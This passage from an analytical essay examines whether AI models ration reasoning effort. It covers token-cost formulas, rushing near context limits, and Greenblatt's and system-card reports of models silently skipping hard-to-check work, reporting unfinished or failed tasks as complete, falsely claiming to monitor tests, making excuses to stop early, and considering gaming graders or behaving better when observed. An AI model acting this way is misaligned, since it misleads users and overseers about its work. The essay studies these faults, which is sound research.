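if d is below v/λ, and zero otherwise. The table takes λ = 1/10,000, so with v = 1 no task is worth attempting once d reaches 10,000.

| Difficulty d | Best t, v = 1 | Success rate | Best t, v = 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 90% | 2,996 | 95% |
| 3,679 | 3,679 | 63% | 6,229 | 82% |
| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% | 7,330 | 60% |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0% | 6,130 | 40% |

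In the column for v = 1, effort rises with difficulty until d = 3,679, which is v/λ divided by e, and then falls. Past that point, each token helps so little that a sensible reasoner makes a short attempt or none.

This model predicts that importance affects token use most on hard tasks, so easy problems are a poor place to look for the effect. If a task was already worth attempting, doubling v adds d × ln 2 tokens. That is about 700 tokens on the easiest task in the table and 5,500 on the one with d = 8,000, where the success rate triples. On the last task, doubling v raises the number of tokens from zero to 6,130.

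An appendix to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* derives the length a model should prefer under the length penalty, assuming that the benefit of further reasoning decays exponentially. With the success curve used here, the result reduces to t* with v fixed at 1. In *Plan and Budget*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a different curve and divided a fixed budget among the parts of one question. They also found that the best allocation rises with difficulty up to a peak and then declines. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports this rise and fall in the output length of actual reasoning models, but attributes the short answers on hard problems to overconfidence.

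The exact numbers assume that the model picks t in advance or cannot tell when it has succeeded. A coding agent with a good set of tests can tell. Each further token then has the same chance of success as the last, so if the first token is worth generating, so is every later one until the tests pass. The agent should use d tokens on average when d is below v/λ and none when it is above. Effort still rises with d at first, but it drops abruptly to zero at d = 10,000 instead of declining gradually from d = 3,679. Doubling the importance then changes nothing for the first three tasks in the table, but the agent should finish the fourth instead of skipping it.

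On the downward slope, even the best policy is only slightly better than doing nothing. With v = 1 and d = 8,000, it yields an expected value of 0.20, which leaves about 0.02 after subtracting 0.18 for compute. Training would barely reward a model for finding this policy, so models near that edge could easily differ from the formula and from each other.

The training recipe matters even more for the first prediction. A constant λ produces the decline on hard tasks, but several recipes deliberately penalise tokens less on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* weakens the penalty on correct answers when few attempts at the problem succeed, and adaptive effort control scales its limit to the length of successful solutions. If the penalty per token is inversely proportional to difficulty, say λ = 0.1/d, the formula becomes t* = d × ln(10v), or about 2.3d at v = 1, so effort keeps rising with difficulty.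 A model that shows this pattern could therefore still be economising, and one that gives up on hard problems may have learned under a fixed penalty.

### Why training might not teach importance

Nothing in these rewards corresponds to v. A correct sum earns 1 whether it adds up a restaurant bill or a drug dose. A model trained on such rewards gets constant feedback on how many tokens it uses, and it gets feedback on difficulty because an attempt that is too short for a hard problem fails, but it gets no feedback on importance. If two problems differ only in how much a correct answer matters, the same response length earns the most reward on both.

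This weakens the case for the popular form of the hypothesis, in which models save their effort for tasks that matter. Training by the published recipes should produce a model that economises equally on equally difficult tasks, so it would work no harder on the medicine labels than on the canteen menus. Any extra care it takes over the labels would have to come from another source, such as imitation of its training text.

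In one experiment, Kleinman and colleagues told a 1.5-billion-parameter model how many points, from one to five, a correct answer would earn, instead of giving it a percentage. They set looser length limits for questions worth more points. After training, the model wrote more and scored higher on those questions. So a small model can learn to treat a statement of value as a reason to work harder, if training rewards it for doing so. The stated points did not change the size of the reward, which was 1 for any correct answer within the limit.

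They also tried a version closer to the formula, in which a correct answer earned a reward of 1, minus λ/p for each token, where p is the number of points the question was worth. Dividing the penalty by p gives the same best length as multiplying the value by p, since t* depends only on the ratio v/λ. With λ at 1/10,000, the formula makes the best answer to a five-point question 1.6d tokens longer than the best answer to a one-point question. The trained model wrote less overall, but did not adjust its answer lengths to the points. With λ ten times higher, it did adjust them, but only within a narrow range, and its answers shrank to under 2,000 tokens on every test. Both runs gave the model an incentive to weigh importance, but with the lower λ it learned only to write less. This is evidence from one small model, but it suggests that training a model to respond to a question's importance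 is harder than training it to respond to a penalty on tokens.

However, the argument holds only if a model responds solely to cues that training rewarded, and models often generalise. A model trained to write more after "Reasoning Effort: 90" has learned that certain words in a prompt call for more work. "A patient's life depends on this" might have some of the same effect, even if training never rewarded extra work after that phrase. An exam in which questions worth different marks share one token budget would show whether models generalise in this way.

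The premise that all tasks carry the same reward could also fail in practice. DeepSeek builds some of its training tasks from failures that its employees report, and people are more likely to report a failure that mattered to them. Each of those tasks may still carry the same reward, but important work would take up a larger share of the training. A grader that applies stricter standards to medical questions would have a stronger effect, because short answers to those questions would fail more often. In the formula, this makes important tasks more difficult without changing v, but the model would still learn to use more compute on them.

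### Rushing near the context limit

In long agent sessions, the clearest sign that models ration their work is that they tend to hurry when they appear to be running out of space in their context window, which is the most text they can process at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tracks how many tokens it has left, a feature Anthropic introduced to help it manage long sessions.

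Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the new model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window. Its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low, so it often did this too early. An instruction at the start of the conversation did not stop the behaviour, so the engineers repeated it at the end of the prompt. The most effective fix was to enable a context window of one million tokens but cap sessions at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally.

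That workaround is close to a controlled experiment, because it changed how much space the model believed it had while keeping the usable space about the same as in the standard version. It is good evidence that a model's belief about its remaining space can reduce its effort. However, Cognition gives no counts, and the long-context version may have differed in other ways.

The result is weaker evidence about motive. A constant penalty per token applies equally throughout a session, so it can't explain why a model works normally for hours and then hurries. A cut-off can explain this. If unfinished runs scored zero or worse in training, a sloppy finish before the limit scored better than a thorough attempt that the limit would have interrupted. Cognition also saw the model write more notes and summaries when its context window was short, and in some cases it spent more tokens on these than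 on solving the problem. This makes sense if the aim is to save work before the context runs out, but not if the aim is to save tokens.

Anthropic confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, in an engineer's account of building applications over several hours. Compaction, in which the software summarises the older parts of a conversation to free up space, was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to start a fresh session with a written handover each time. They could stop doing this with Claude Opus 4.5 because it had largely stopped hurrying. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published the following month, makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone with the same surrounding software.

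Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a different experience with the same model. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he writes that Opus 4.5 often declared a large task finished just before it ran out of context, with parts of the work undone. Both accounts may be accurate. Anthropic's engineer gave the model one feature at a time and had a second agent test the result, which would have caught an early finish immediately. Greenblatt set large, loosely specified tasks, including replicating a research paper, and saw the problem in Claude Code with its default prompts. Neither counted how often the model stopped early.

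Greenblatt guesses that training either rewarded finishing sooner, through a length penalty, or made it risky to continue, because the limit cut off long runs or the training software handled compaction badly. His observations of the next model, Opus 4.6, fit the second explanation less well. It has a window of one million tokens but tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. Perhaps its training runs were seldom longer than that, or perhaps its ability had begun to suffer, since Anthropic notes that models lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. Repeating Cognition's trick would help narrow down the cause. If a model is told it has a much larger window and still stops at the same point, it isn't stopping because it believes it is running out of room.

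Greenblatt also found that stating a budget made the problem worse. Models used the budget as a reason to stop before using it up, and some cited time constraints that did not exist. When he questioned one of them, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He gives this little weight, because a model's account of its own motives may be no better than a guess by another model reading the same transcript. Early stopping under a generous budget is what one would expect if models had learned to save tokens, and a hard limit doesn't explain it.

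Saving compute does not explain everything he saw, however. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped tended to be the tricky ones, where a reader could not easily tell whether the work was complete. A length penalty might explain this if those parts were also the longest. But it would not easily explain why the model often failed to mention that it had skipped them, since a sentence admitting the omission would have added only about twenty tokens.

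## The view that models skimp where it will not be noticed

If training rewards work that looks finished, models may learn not to mention the work they skip, because admitting a gap would lower the reward. Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects this is why models silently skip the parts of his large tasks that are hard to do and hard to check. They usually admit the gap as soon as he asks.

### Greenblatt's cases

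In Greenblatt's fullest example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one part can wait without holding up the rest, and to make it interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that covered the conversion and the tests. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed only because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it replied that it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did part of the job without mentioning the rest.

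Other cases involve no hard work. A model ran a script to set up some new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. When Greenblatt found the machines misconfigured and asked about them, it turned out that the model had already detected the script's failure. On another occasion, a model built a set of questions that should each have taken several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of a middle step. Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, and the model showed him a tidy sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named the flaw.

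The failed script is the clearest evidence here. Passing on an error message takes no skill and few tokens, so neither limited ability nor a habit of saving compute explains the omission well. The unfinished conversion is more ambiguous. Greenblatt suggests that the model may have avoided changing existing tests because training punishes that as cheating. He also found models reluctant to test a finished program end to end, but says this may partly be poor engineering judgement.

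All of this comes from one person's experience. Greenblatt works on unusually hard tasks, many of them far from ordinary programming, and often lets agents run for long periods without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on routine code to see much less of the problem. He mostly used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but his work changed at about the time he switched, which makes the two harder to compare. Some people have told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less. His tasks are also near the limit of what models can do, where it is hardest to tell whether a model skipped part of a task or could not do it.

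### How grading can reward a silent omission

Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He calls the result apparent-success-seeking, a fairly general tendency to make work look successful, even if that makes the work worse.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a grader gives a task 1 if it notices nothing wrong and 0 if it notices a problem. For one part of the task, let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, b the chance that the grader notices a botched attempt, and s the chance that it notices a silent omission. If the rest of the task is fine, attempting this part earns 1 − (1 − p) × b on average and skipping it earns 1 − s. Skipping therefore pays better when

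s < (1 − p) × b

| Part of the task | p | b | s | Reward for attempting | Reward for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, omission hard to notice | 95% | 60% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Hard, omission easy to notice | 50% | 60% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Hard, omission hard to notice | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Skipping is worthwhile only for the part of a task that is both hard to do and hard to check, which is the pattern Greenblatt describes. If the model mentions the omission, the chance that it is noticed, s, rises to 1 and the reward falls to zero, so the same training also teaches the model not to mention what it skipped.

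Partial credit for admitting an omission would not fix this. On the hard part whose omission is hard to notice, an admission would have to score more than 0.80 to beat skipping the part silently. It would then also beat an honest attempt, so the model would learn to skip the part and say so. A more attentive grader would fix the problem, because an honest attempt scores highest once the chance of noticing the omission passes 30 percent.

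The calculation leaves out any penalty on tokens, which would make skipping more attractive. If the attempt takes 2,000 tokens at 1/10,000 of a point each, skipping saves 0.2 points, and the grader has to notice more than 50 percent of omissions before attempting scores better than skipping. A length penalty and a lenient grader can therefore both encourage skipping, and one can't tell from a single skipped part which was responsible. One could separate them by looking at work whose omission a grader would always notice. A lenient grader gives no reason to skip such work, but a token penalty still does if the attempt takes many tokens and is unlikely to succeed.

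A model does not have to think about graders to skimp where they will not notice, and the habit can carry over to users who never grade anything.

### Anthropic's tests of diligence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety and capability report published with the model in May, includes four tests of related behaviour. Anthropic says it now treats diligence as a matter of alignment, meaning whether a model tries to do what its users and developers want, because the reason models omit important facts has changed. Early Claude models usually had not noticed the facts they omitted. Recent models increasingly notice them but still don't mention them, perhaps because they are focused on the task or because the facts would be inconvenient.

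For its "lazy investigation" test, Anthropic wrote small programs designed to mislead. Suppose one file starts a job with a time limit of 900 seconds, and the number passes through two more files to a function that silently caps it at 300. A model that traces the number will report a limit of 300 seconds, while one that guesses from the names will report 900. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to answer every problem of this type correctly. Opus 4.7, the next best, was wrong 25 percent of the time.

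Opus 4.7 should easily be able to follow a value through a few small files, so Anthropic's interpretation that it cut corners is plausible. But Anthropic doesn't report how well the model does when told to open every file, so some of the 25 percent could be honest mistakes.

A test with flawed data gives better evidence of a choice. Claude has to compute a figure from a dataset with a few broken measurements. The code it uses may, for example, count each broken measurement as zero, which distorts the average. In most failures, Claude noticed that the method was questionable and reported the number anyway. Opus 4.5, the model behind many of Greenblatt's complaints, was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number on this test.

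Anthropic tested whether models describe finished work honestly by giving them the record of a coding session that had partly failed, with failing tests or missing features, and asking for a summary. The request was open-ended and sometimes included praise for a job well done. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only a few organisations could use at the time. (Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but its figures show a drop of more than sevenfold.) The models had not done the work they summarised, so the test measures whether they are candid about someone else's shortcuts, not whether they would take shortcuts themselves.

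In the fourth test, the model must give the exact command to run a tool it has never seen. In one version, the user quotes a colleague's slightly wrong example, and the model should check the example with the tools provided instead of confirming it. Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly, with an error rate less than a tenth of Opus 4.7's.

Anthropic calls all four tests "toy" evaluations. It warns that good scores on them predict little about these failures, because the tests are short and it expects the failures mostly in long sessions. The results therefore do little to contradict Greenblatt's account, since most of the skipping he saw came after an agent had already done a lot of work.

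Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also has a test called "lazy investigation", but the task is different, so the scores don't continue the earlier series. Claude has to find out why a computing job is failing when the evidence is confusing, and a careless reading would lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. The right decision in every problem is to do nothing. A model that investigates poorly but hesitates to act can therefore do well, and Anthropic attributes Opus 4.7's lead over the newer Mythos 5 to this. Opus 5 got every problem right. On the test with flawed data, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 performed equally well, so that test no longer separates the newest models.

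Anthropic's broader audit of Opus 5 is more informative. In about 3,200 simulated investigations, one AI model probed Opus 5 and another scored its behaviour. Anthropic reports a substantial improvement in the score for failing to disclose bad or lazy behaviour earlier in the same session. This fits Greenblatt's forecast of about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year. But he expected similar behaviour to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it, and an audit scored by a model is poorly suited to finding it there.

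### Early stopping in long sessions

People who used the models before release reported on how they behaved in long sessions. Anthropic lists excessive hesitation and early stopping among the recurring complaints about Opus 4.8. The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic does not say how frequent these problems were, and adds that some of the feedback disagrees with its measurements.

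The card also includes five transcripts in which Opus 4.8 fell short of a human researcher, and labels two of them as cases where the model skipped a check that would have taken little effort. A blog essay, *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), quotes from the transcripts at length. In a three-day session, the model was supposed to watch a set of automated tests until they passed. It kept reporting that it was watching them, although the monitoring process had lapsed. The user noticed failing tests before the model did, and when the user finally asked whether it was really watching, the model admitted that it was not.

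In another case, a user wanted to run a scan and then check the billing figures it produced. The model solved a series of setup problems, got the scan to run, said the task was done and asked whether the user needed anything else. It had not checked the figures, which were the reason for running the scan.

Both transcripts show the pattern Greenblatt described, with a newer model and different users. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate weaknesses, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. If the model lost track of its goal over hundreds of turns, that would also explain the billing case without any tendency to avoid work.

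The reported internal evidence is more striking but harder to assess. Before publication, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that those discussions prominently described a pattern of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It added that interpretability evidence, from methods that examine a model's internal activity, suggested that Opus 4.8 was aware of the shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but the card contains no experiment that shows this awareness. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* treats it as established that the model knows it is making an excuse, but one sentence in a review is not enough evidence for that claim.

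The card does document a model's knowledge of other kinds of falsehood. When a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe a missing image, it invented a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but an internal feature associated with missing attachments became active. So a model can register a problem internally without reporting it, at least in this case.

The essay argues more broadly that training models for measurable diligence makes them lazier in work that nobody measures. The calculation above shows how that could happen, but the essay includes no measurements of such work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 speculated more than earlier models, in its written reasoning, about how a grader would assess it. In roughly 0.1 percent of training episodes, it considered satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the intent of the task. The company called this the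 most concerning trend in the model's training, because it may mean that the model prioritises appearing to succeed. It also found that misleading claims about task success had become rarer overall, and concluded that the trend had not made outward behaviour worse. In its review, Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation had specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

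Pilot users of Opus 5 also complained of the opposite fault, saying that at higher effort settings it could get stuck reconsidering its answer and repeating checks. But Mythos 5, which reviewed that card, cited internal reports that Opus 5 sometimes passed on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without verifying them. The same model can evidently check too much in some cases and too little in others, so measuring its average effort would hide the problem.

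### Working for a reviewer

If training has taught models to skip what a grader would miss, they should do more when they expect a capable reviewer. Some models seem to behave this way, although the evidence is indirect.

Greenblatt found that when an AI reviewer complained about missing work, his agents often made an excuse, such as calling the gap a documented limitation or saying it could be left for later. They were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. The view that models skimp where it will not be noticed predicts this difference if excuses work better on AI reviewers, and Greenblatt says they often did. But developers also train models to follow users' wishes, so an agent might defer to a user without expecting closer inspection.

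Anthropic tried to manipulate a model's expectation of being monitored. Its researchers recorded the internal activity of an early version of Opus 4.8 on prompts indicating that someone was monitoring or reviewing its outputs, and on prompts indicating that nobody was. The difference between the average activity on the two sets of prompts gives a direction that roughly represents being monitored. They built similar directions for being tested and for behaving differently when observed, then suppressed each direction while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios. Important omissions and unprompted deception both became more common. Anthropic tentatively concluded that a model's awareness of being evaluated may modestly increase its honesty and thoroughness.

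Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. The monitoring direction is the most relevant to whether the model expects review, but suppressing it degraded the model's output more than suppressing the other two did, so some of the omissions could be mistakes caused by that damage.

One case in the Opus 5 card comes closer to showing that models skimp where it will not be noticed. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and found that one receipt broke two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would double-count. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and add a note about the overlap, but its final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short English phrases. At the point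 where the model was deciding what to do, the tool produced "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader.

Saving tokens is an unlikely motive here too. However, Anthropic drew the case from transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, and the translation tool is itself a model that can be wrong. With a similar tool, Anthropic estimated that about 5 percent of Opus 4.8's training episodes contained thoughts about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned. It estimated that the model seemed to exploit the grader in 0.5 percent of episodes, counting those where the prompt brought up grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

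### Trained habit and sandbagging

A habit of leaving out what graders miss differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and passes the result off as its best work. Greenblatt doubts that the behaviour he describes is deliberate. He attributes it to a jumble of learned rules of thumb and motivated reasoning, and sees no sign of a coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage. He also says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, though their reports were often very misleading.

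Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it wants from the model, tells Claude not to secretly withhold full effort on assigned tasks. Because the rule only covers secret withholding, a model doesn't break it by working briefly when the user chose a low effort setting, or by openly declining part of a task. The watcher that had stopped watching clearly fell short of the rule, since the user believed that the work was continuing. But this could have happened without any intention to deceive, if the model remembered starting the process and wrote its updates without checking it again.

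A model can falsely say that it is unable to do something without intending to mislead the user. Suppose that a model can draw a certain picture but has learned not to, and tells the user that it cannot. If polite refusals in its training text often began with "I can't", the model may only be repeating the phrase. Calling this sandbagging would require some reason to think that the model made the claim so that the user would underestimate its abilities.

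Developers look for sandbagging mainly in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model might gain by appearing weak because a high score could lead to tighter restrictions. Anthropic sampled 780 transcripts from tests of Opus 4.8 on biology and automated AI research. Mythos Preview scored each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and a researcher read the five that scored above a low threshold. None showed clear signs of deliberate sandbagging. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found none either.

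Anthropic examined 850 Opus 5 transcripts, including some from cybersecurity tests, and singled out eighteen. In sixteen of them, the model found a way to score more points but decided against it, on the grounds that this would be gaming the test or would miss its point. Deliberate underperformance therefore isn't always sandbagging, since a model may accept a lower score to avoid cheating. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

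Audits of this kind can only catch what shows up in a model's text. They also rely on one Claude model to judge another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that models from one family may agree only because they share assumptions.

The audits also have little bearing on Greenblatt's complaint. They tested for sandbagging, in which a model does poor work so that it appears less capable than it is, whereas Greenblatt's complaint is that models present incomplete work as complete so that they appear to have succeeded. A model could show no sign of sandbagging in biology tests and still often pass off incomplete work as finished in ordinary office tasks.

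### What would show intent

The model's ready admission is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Greenblatt reads it as a sign that the model might have known at some level that it had not finished. But by the time he asks, the whole session is in the model's context, and it can find the gap by rereading. A simple control would be to give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, or to a different model, and ask the same question. If that model finds the gap just as quickly, the admission shows only that the gap was easy to find once someone had asked. Failing to check without being asked would still be a fault, but it would not be a concealed decision to leave the work unfinished.

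Better evidence would come from changing what the model has to gain by skimping. A habit of skimping should follow the cues that mattered in training, such as whether a part looks hard to check, while a model that calculates where to skimp should respond to the actual situation, even an unfamiliar one. Suppose a tester truthfully tells the model that reviewers will inspect only the documentation this time and not the code. If the model moves its effort into the documentation, it is using information about the review and not just reacting to the type of work. This would not prove an intention to deceive, because a sensible employee might also put more care into what the client will read. The case becomes stronger if the model then describes the neglected code as thoroughly tested, and stronger still if it does extra work to support that description, since inattention can explain an omission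 but is unlikely to produce false evidence.

Greenblatt found that when he ruled out one excuse for stopping early, his agents often gave another. A single learned phrase would not explain this. The agents could be pursuing a goal by whatever means are available, or they could have learned many excuses. Distinguishing these explanations would require situations in which none of the familiar excuses applied.

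Internal evidence could settle more than behaviour can if it showed that, before writing its report and not only after being questioned, the model represented the part as unfinished and as something it could do. Researchers would then have to suppress that representation and see whether the report changed. If the model still claimed to have finished, the representation was present but did not affect the claim. Anthropic's experiment with the monitoring direction used this kind of intervention, but on the model's representation of being observed rather than of what it had left undone.

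## Do models spend more on harder tasks?

Testers need to know how a model's effort changes with difficulty alone before they can show that it saved effort on a task because the task looked unimportant. In most studies, models write more reasoning on harder tasks even when nothing depends on the answer. There are clear exceptions, and two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how an effort setting affects this pattern.

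### Reasoning length and human response times

Timing people is one way to rank tasks by difficulty without relying on the model. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning closely followed human response times across seven kinds of task. The correlation between task averages was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Vankov and colleagues were not convinced. When they changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also reasoned at length about 2 + 2. They concluded that the length of reasoning might reflect a trained tendency to be wordy.

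Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, followed this up in May with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used six sets of problems that already had human response times: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, checks of logical consistency, chains of comparisons, and everyday judgements about causes. Both models attempted every problem at low, medium and high effort. The correlation between the average number of reasoning tokens per set and human response time was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

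Each of those figures rests on only six points, one per set of problems. The usual formula gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.3 to 0.99, which is far too wide to justify reporting three decimals. Comparisons within arithmetic are better evidence. Hu and Wang compared subtraction with addition, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two digits with one. Across both models, both formats and all three settings, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the models' token counts showed a similar difference, which a general habit of wordiness would not produce.

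Developers train reasoning models largely on problems like these, which have right answers. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) tested judgments that have no right answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. People took 31 percent longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more reasoning.

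For single decisions, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. Human timings are noisy, and even a predictor that captured the main effects of everything Davidson varied would reach only about 0.26 on single decisions. Reasoning length is therefore much better at showing which kinds of decision people find hard than at predicting how hard they find any one decision.

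The same data suggest that, in this task, the models reasoned more when the decision was closer, even though the content was less serious. They wrote more about two posts without slurs than about a racist post paired with a harmless one, where the choice is obvious. The increase ranged from 109 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,009 percent for Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5 9B.

### Longer reasoning on the simpler question

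A much-quoted counterexample comes from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 answered three questions. One required a sum, one required squaring a number, and the third required taking a sum and then squaring it. The model wrote about 300 more reasoning tokens on the squaring question than on the combined one, and its accuracy on the squaring question was 12.5 percent lower. The Decoder's article *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* instead reports the lower accuracy on the combined question, where it would be expected.

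This is a single example, picked to illustrate a problem. The researchers drew eight answers per question in their main tests, so the drop of 12.5 percent, or one in eight, may be due to one wrong answer.

Their systematic test found the usual pattern of longer reasoning on problems with more steps. They wrote 40 problems in maths, science, language and code, each built around a step that they could repeat between 1 and 30 times, such as updating a table of numbers. In nine of ten open models, reasoning length rose almost perfectly with the number of steps (rank correlations of 0.967 or higher). Those correlations use averages over all 40 problems, which smooths out much of the irregularity in individual problems. The exception, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, tended to write less on the longer language problems and wrote no reasoning at all on some code questions.

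Models' token use was much further from the expected amount when two unrelated questions shared a prompt. If a model needs 2,000 tokens for one question and 3,000 for another, it should need about 5,000 for both together. Across 250 pairs of maths questions, the ten models' token use differed from that sum by between 32 and 53 percent. The measure doesn't distinguish writing too much from writing too little, and some of the gap is random variation between attempts, so the result does not prove that models generally put less effort into combined questions.

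In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model does seem to cut corners. It averaged 2,177 tokens on a question about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and it answered both correctly every time. Given both questions in one prompt, it wrote 732 tokens and was right in only 25 percent of its attempts. Zhang and colleagues then retrained it on examples in which the response to a combined question was about as long as the responses to its parts put together. After that, it wrote 4,300 tokens on the same prompt and was right 87.5 percent of the time.

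This fits the definition of under-investment, because the model could solve both questions and more work would have helped. But it is weak evidence that the model was saving compute. DeepSeek trained it to imitate the output of the full DeepSeek-R1, without adding a length penalty. The format of two numbered questions may have prompted short, textbook-style answers.

### Ceiling or multiplier?

A low effort setting could change this pattern by capping the number of tokens a model writes or by reducing it proportionally on every task. Suppose a model at high effort writes 200 tokens on a sum and 20,000 on a proof. A ceiling of 5,000 tokens would cut the proof to 5,000 and leave the sum at 200. A multiplier of one quarter would also cut the proof to 5,000, but it would cut the sum to 50. Comparing token counts on easy tasks at high and low effort would therefore distinguish a ceiling from a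 multiplier.

Hu and Wang favour the ceiling. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, tasks in a computer terminal and repairs to real software. They then picked out the tasks each model had solved at every effort setting, so that extra effort could not have raised the success rate.

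The models still spent far more on those tasks at higher effort settings. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for a software repair rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. On the terminal tasks, the same change multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Sun and colleagues concluded that effort acts like a fixed multiplier on computation.

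Hu and Wang's stable correlations don't show whether the effort setting acts as a ceiling or a multiplier. Multiplying every token count by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged, so a multiplier would also have produced three nearly equal figures. Their evidence for a ceiling comes from a separate check, in which average token counts on arithmetic were almost the same at low and high effort. Counts on the longer tasks changed somewhat more, but only a little compared with the differences between tasks. These results fit a ceiling that the model rarely reaches, but they also fit a setting that has hardly any effect.

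Hu and Wang counted the reasoning tokens in a single answer, while Sun and colleagues added up the bill for a whole task. An agent processes the conversation so far at every model call, so its bill grows faster than the amount it writes. As GPT-5.6-sol went from 14.7 to 28.4 calls per repair, its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which accounts for 44 percent of the increase in the total bill. But the charges for its output also rose, from about $0.10 to $0.64. The difference in measures therefore makes the disagreement between the studies look larger than it is, but doesn't explain it.

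The tasks explain more, because a model has little left to do once it has added two small numbers but can always run another test when repairing software. Sun and colleagues counted these checks in the transcripts. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. GPT-5.6-sol also changed its strategy by looking up the official fix more often, which it could sometimes find in the history supplied with the software. It read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at xhigh. The cost figures come from this version of the test, so some of the extra money may have been spent on looking up the answer.

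However, the effort setting can have large effects on simple tasks too. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that GPT-5's reasoning on simple choices cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. The first ratio is so large because the model writes very little at minimal effort. The cost still roughly triples from low to medium, although the choices hardly call for extended thought.

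The difference could also come from the models themselves. No model appears in both studies, and laboratories build their effort settings differently, as Sun and colleagues point out. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a strict ceiling, because its reasoning is interrupted when it reaches a budget. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was trained with a penalty on attempts that exceeded a budget for the problem, which should also work much like a ceiling. Inkling's training penalized every token, which affects short answers as well as long ones. The effort setting in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash looks more like a multiplier, since the same change in stated effort made answers two to three times longer on all eight of DeepSeek's tests.

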